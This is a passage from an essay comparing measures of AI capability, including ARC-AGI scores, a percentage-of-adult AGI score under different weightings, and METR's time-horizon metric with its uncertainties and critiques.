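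OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 retain its earlier reasoning and compress its history when that became too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with OpenAI's. The persona prompt had a similar effect on GPT-4.5 in the Turing test. One could defend the higher score by arguing that people remember their own reasoning too, so a model that can't is at a disadvantage. If so, software settings accounted for much of the apparent gap between the old score and the human level.

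Contest scores also measure whole systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains how one entry reached 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards with a freely available Chinese model. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model wrote and tested programs that might transform the grids, and another step revised their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each copy tried a few moves at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

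ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows the cost per task next to each score, because the organisers consider efficiency part of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. Reporting cost is sensible, since a machine that solves a puzzle by trying a million programs has done something different from a person who sees the answer. It also gives progress a second dimension, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a system that gains five points at ten times the cost is an improvement.

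### A percentage of a well-educated adult

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided general intelligence into ten areas, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model psychologists developed from a century of tests on people. Each area is worth 10 points, so a machine that matches the adult in all of them scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

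| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

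This measure is much more informative than a win rate because a developer can see that GPT-5 was good at mathematics but couldn't store new memories. It also has a defined human level, which most benchmarks lack. But the total could easily mislead readers into thinking that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to human intelligence.

The equal weights are a choice, and other weights change the total a lot. Suppose someone who cares about schoolwork gives knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20% each and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining seven areas. GPT-5 then scores 0.2 × (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) + 0.4 × 2.8/7, or 74%. Someone who cares about memory might instead give 20% each to the three areas that involve it (working memory, storage and retrieval).

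| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Share of GPT-4's remaining distance that GPT-5 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% | 41% |
| More for school subjects | 41% | 74% | 56% |
| More for memory | 24% | 44% | 26% |

With more extreme weights, GPT-5 could score anything from 0%, if only memory storage counted, to 100%, if only mathematics counted. Equal weights are no more neutral than other weights, because they depend on how psychologists happened to divide up the mind. If psychologists had treated the three kinds of memory as one area, memory would count for an eighth of the total instead of three tenths.

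Adding up the areas also assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against this, noting that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The score would overstate such a system's usefulness as an employee, because it would forget each day's work overnight.

In their 2007 survey, Legg and Hutter criticised a similar, earlier proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski to define intelligence as excelling at all established tests of human intelligence. Such tests rely on the test taker being more than a collection of methods for answering test questions. People are, so a person who does well on a few puzzles can probably do many other things. A machine might do just as well on the puzzles and be nearly useless at other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by asking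 testers to check whether a system can do the underlying task and not just answer the questions in a particular data set. That makes it harder to succeed with narrow tricks, but it doesn't show that the ten areas relate to one another in machines as they do in people.

The cap of 10 points per area hides progress above the human level. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. GPT-5.6 has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem, but would get no extra points for it. Scores of zero are also hard to interpret, since GPT-4 got zero for reasoning even though it could solve some new problems.

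### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For instance, if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the chance of success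 falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, T is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals T, the chance of success is 1/2. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

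Hours are a better unit than percentage points for this purpose. Anyone who has had a job knows roughly what a two-hour task is, while five points on Humanity's Last Exam mean little even to specialists. Hours also have no maximum, so METR can add longer tasks when models master the existing ones and still report results in the same unit. Grading conversation by how long a machine passes as human has a similar advantage, but a longer conversation isn't necessarily harder, while longer software tasks usually are.

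Equal multiples of human task time don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early growth in time horizons may have come from models crossing this range.

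The scale has no human end point either, so any goal, such as a working month of about 167 hours, is arbitrary. A model at 27 hours has covered 16% of that month in hours. Measured in doublings from one hour, it has completed 4.8 of the 7.4 it needs, or 64%. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in less than ten months. Neither percentage is the true distance, but doublings are more useful for forecasting.

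### How reliable the hours are

The estimates become very uncertain when a model can do nearly all the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The harder tasks of November 2026 were a response to this saturation, which also affects exams.

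Estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's evidence is better for how fast the horizons are growing than for how long they are.

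The estimated growth rate depends on the choice of tasks, which that check did not vary. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A model's horizon also doesn't show for certain whether it will succeed at any single task. METR explains that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks near that length and always failed at another third. A win rate that averages over very different judges is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who needs reliability would prefer a 99% horizon, but METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

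The most serious limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people nevertheless share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

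Companies' records of their own work support METR's caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much its agents contribute to research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, far short of a 27-hour horizon. Their success also varied greatly with the type of task, as they managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

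In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those on real work at Google. These ratios are rough because Naam converted a different index of AI capability into hours. But the gap is too large for the conversion alone to explain, so "27 hours" poorly describes what a model can do in an ordinary office.

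METR has started to include work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but these again require the human judges whom Hernández-Orallo wanted to replace.

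### The measures compared

Few of these measures involve conversation. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. A model could therefore reach a time horizon of several months without being tested on whether it can settle a misunderstanding with a colleague.

| Measure | Unit | Human anchor | Ceiling | Coverage of conversation |
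|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Weighted expected reward | None | AIXI's score | In theory, with a tiny weight |
| Text compression | Bits per character | About 1 bit | The unpredictability of the text | Only if the text is dialogue |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Share of questions right | No score for the whole exam | 100% | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Percentage score on games | Games that people can solve | 100%, which a model reached in 2026 | None |
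| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Percentage of an adult's abilities | 100% by definition | 100% | Reading, writing and speech, but no open conversation |
| METR's time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | Times of people who succeeded | Longest tasks available | None |
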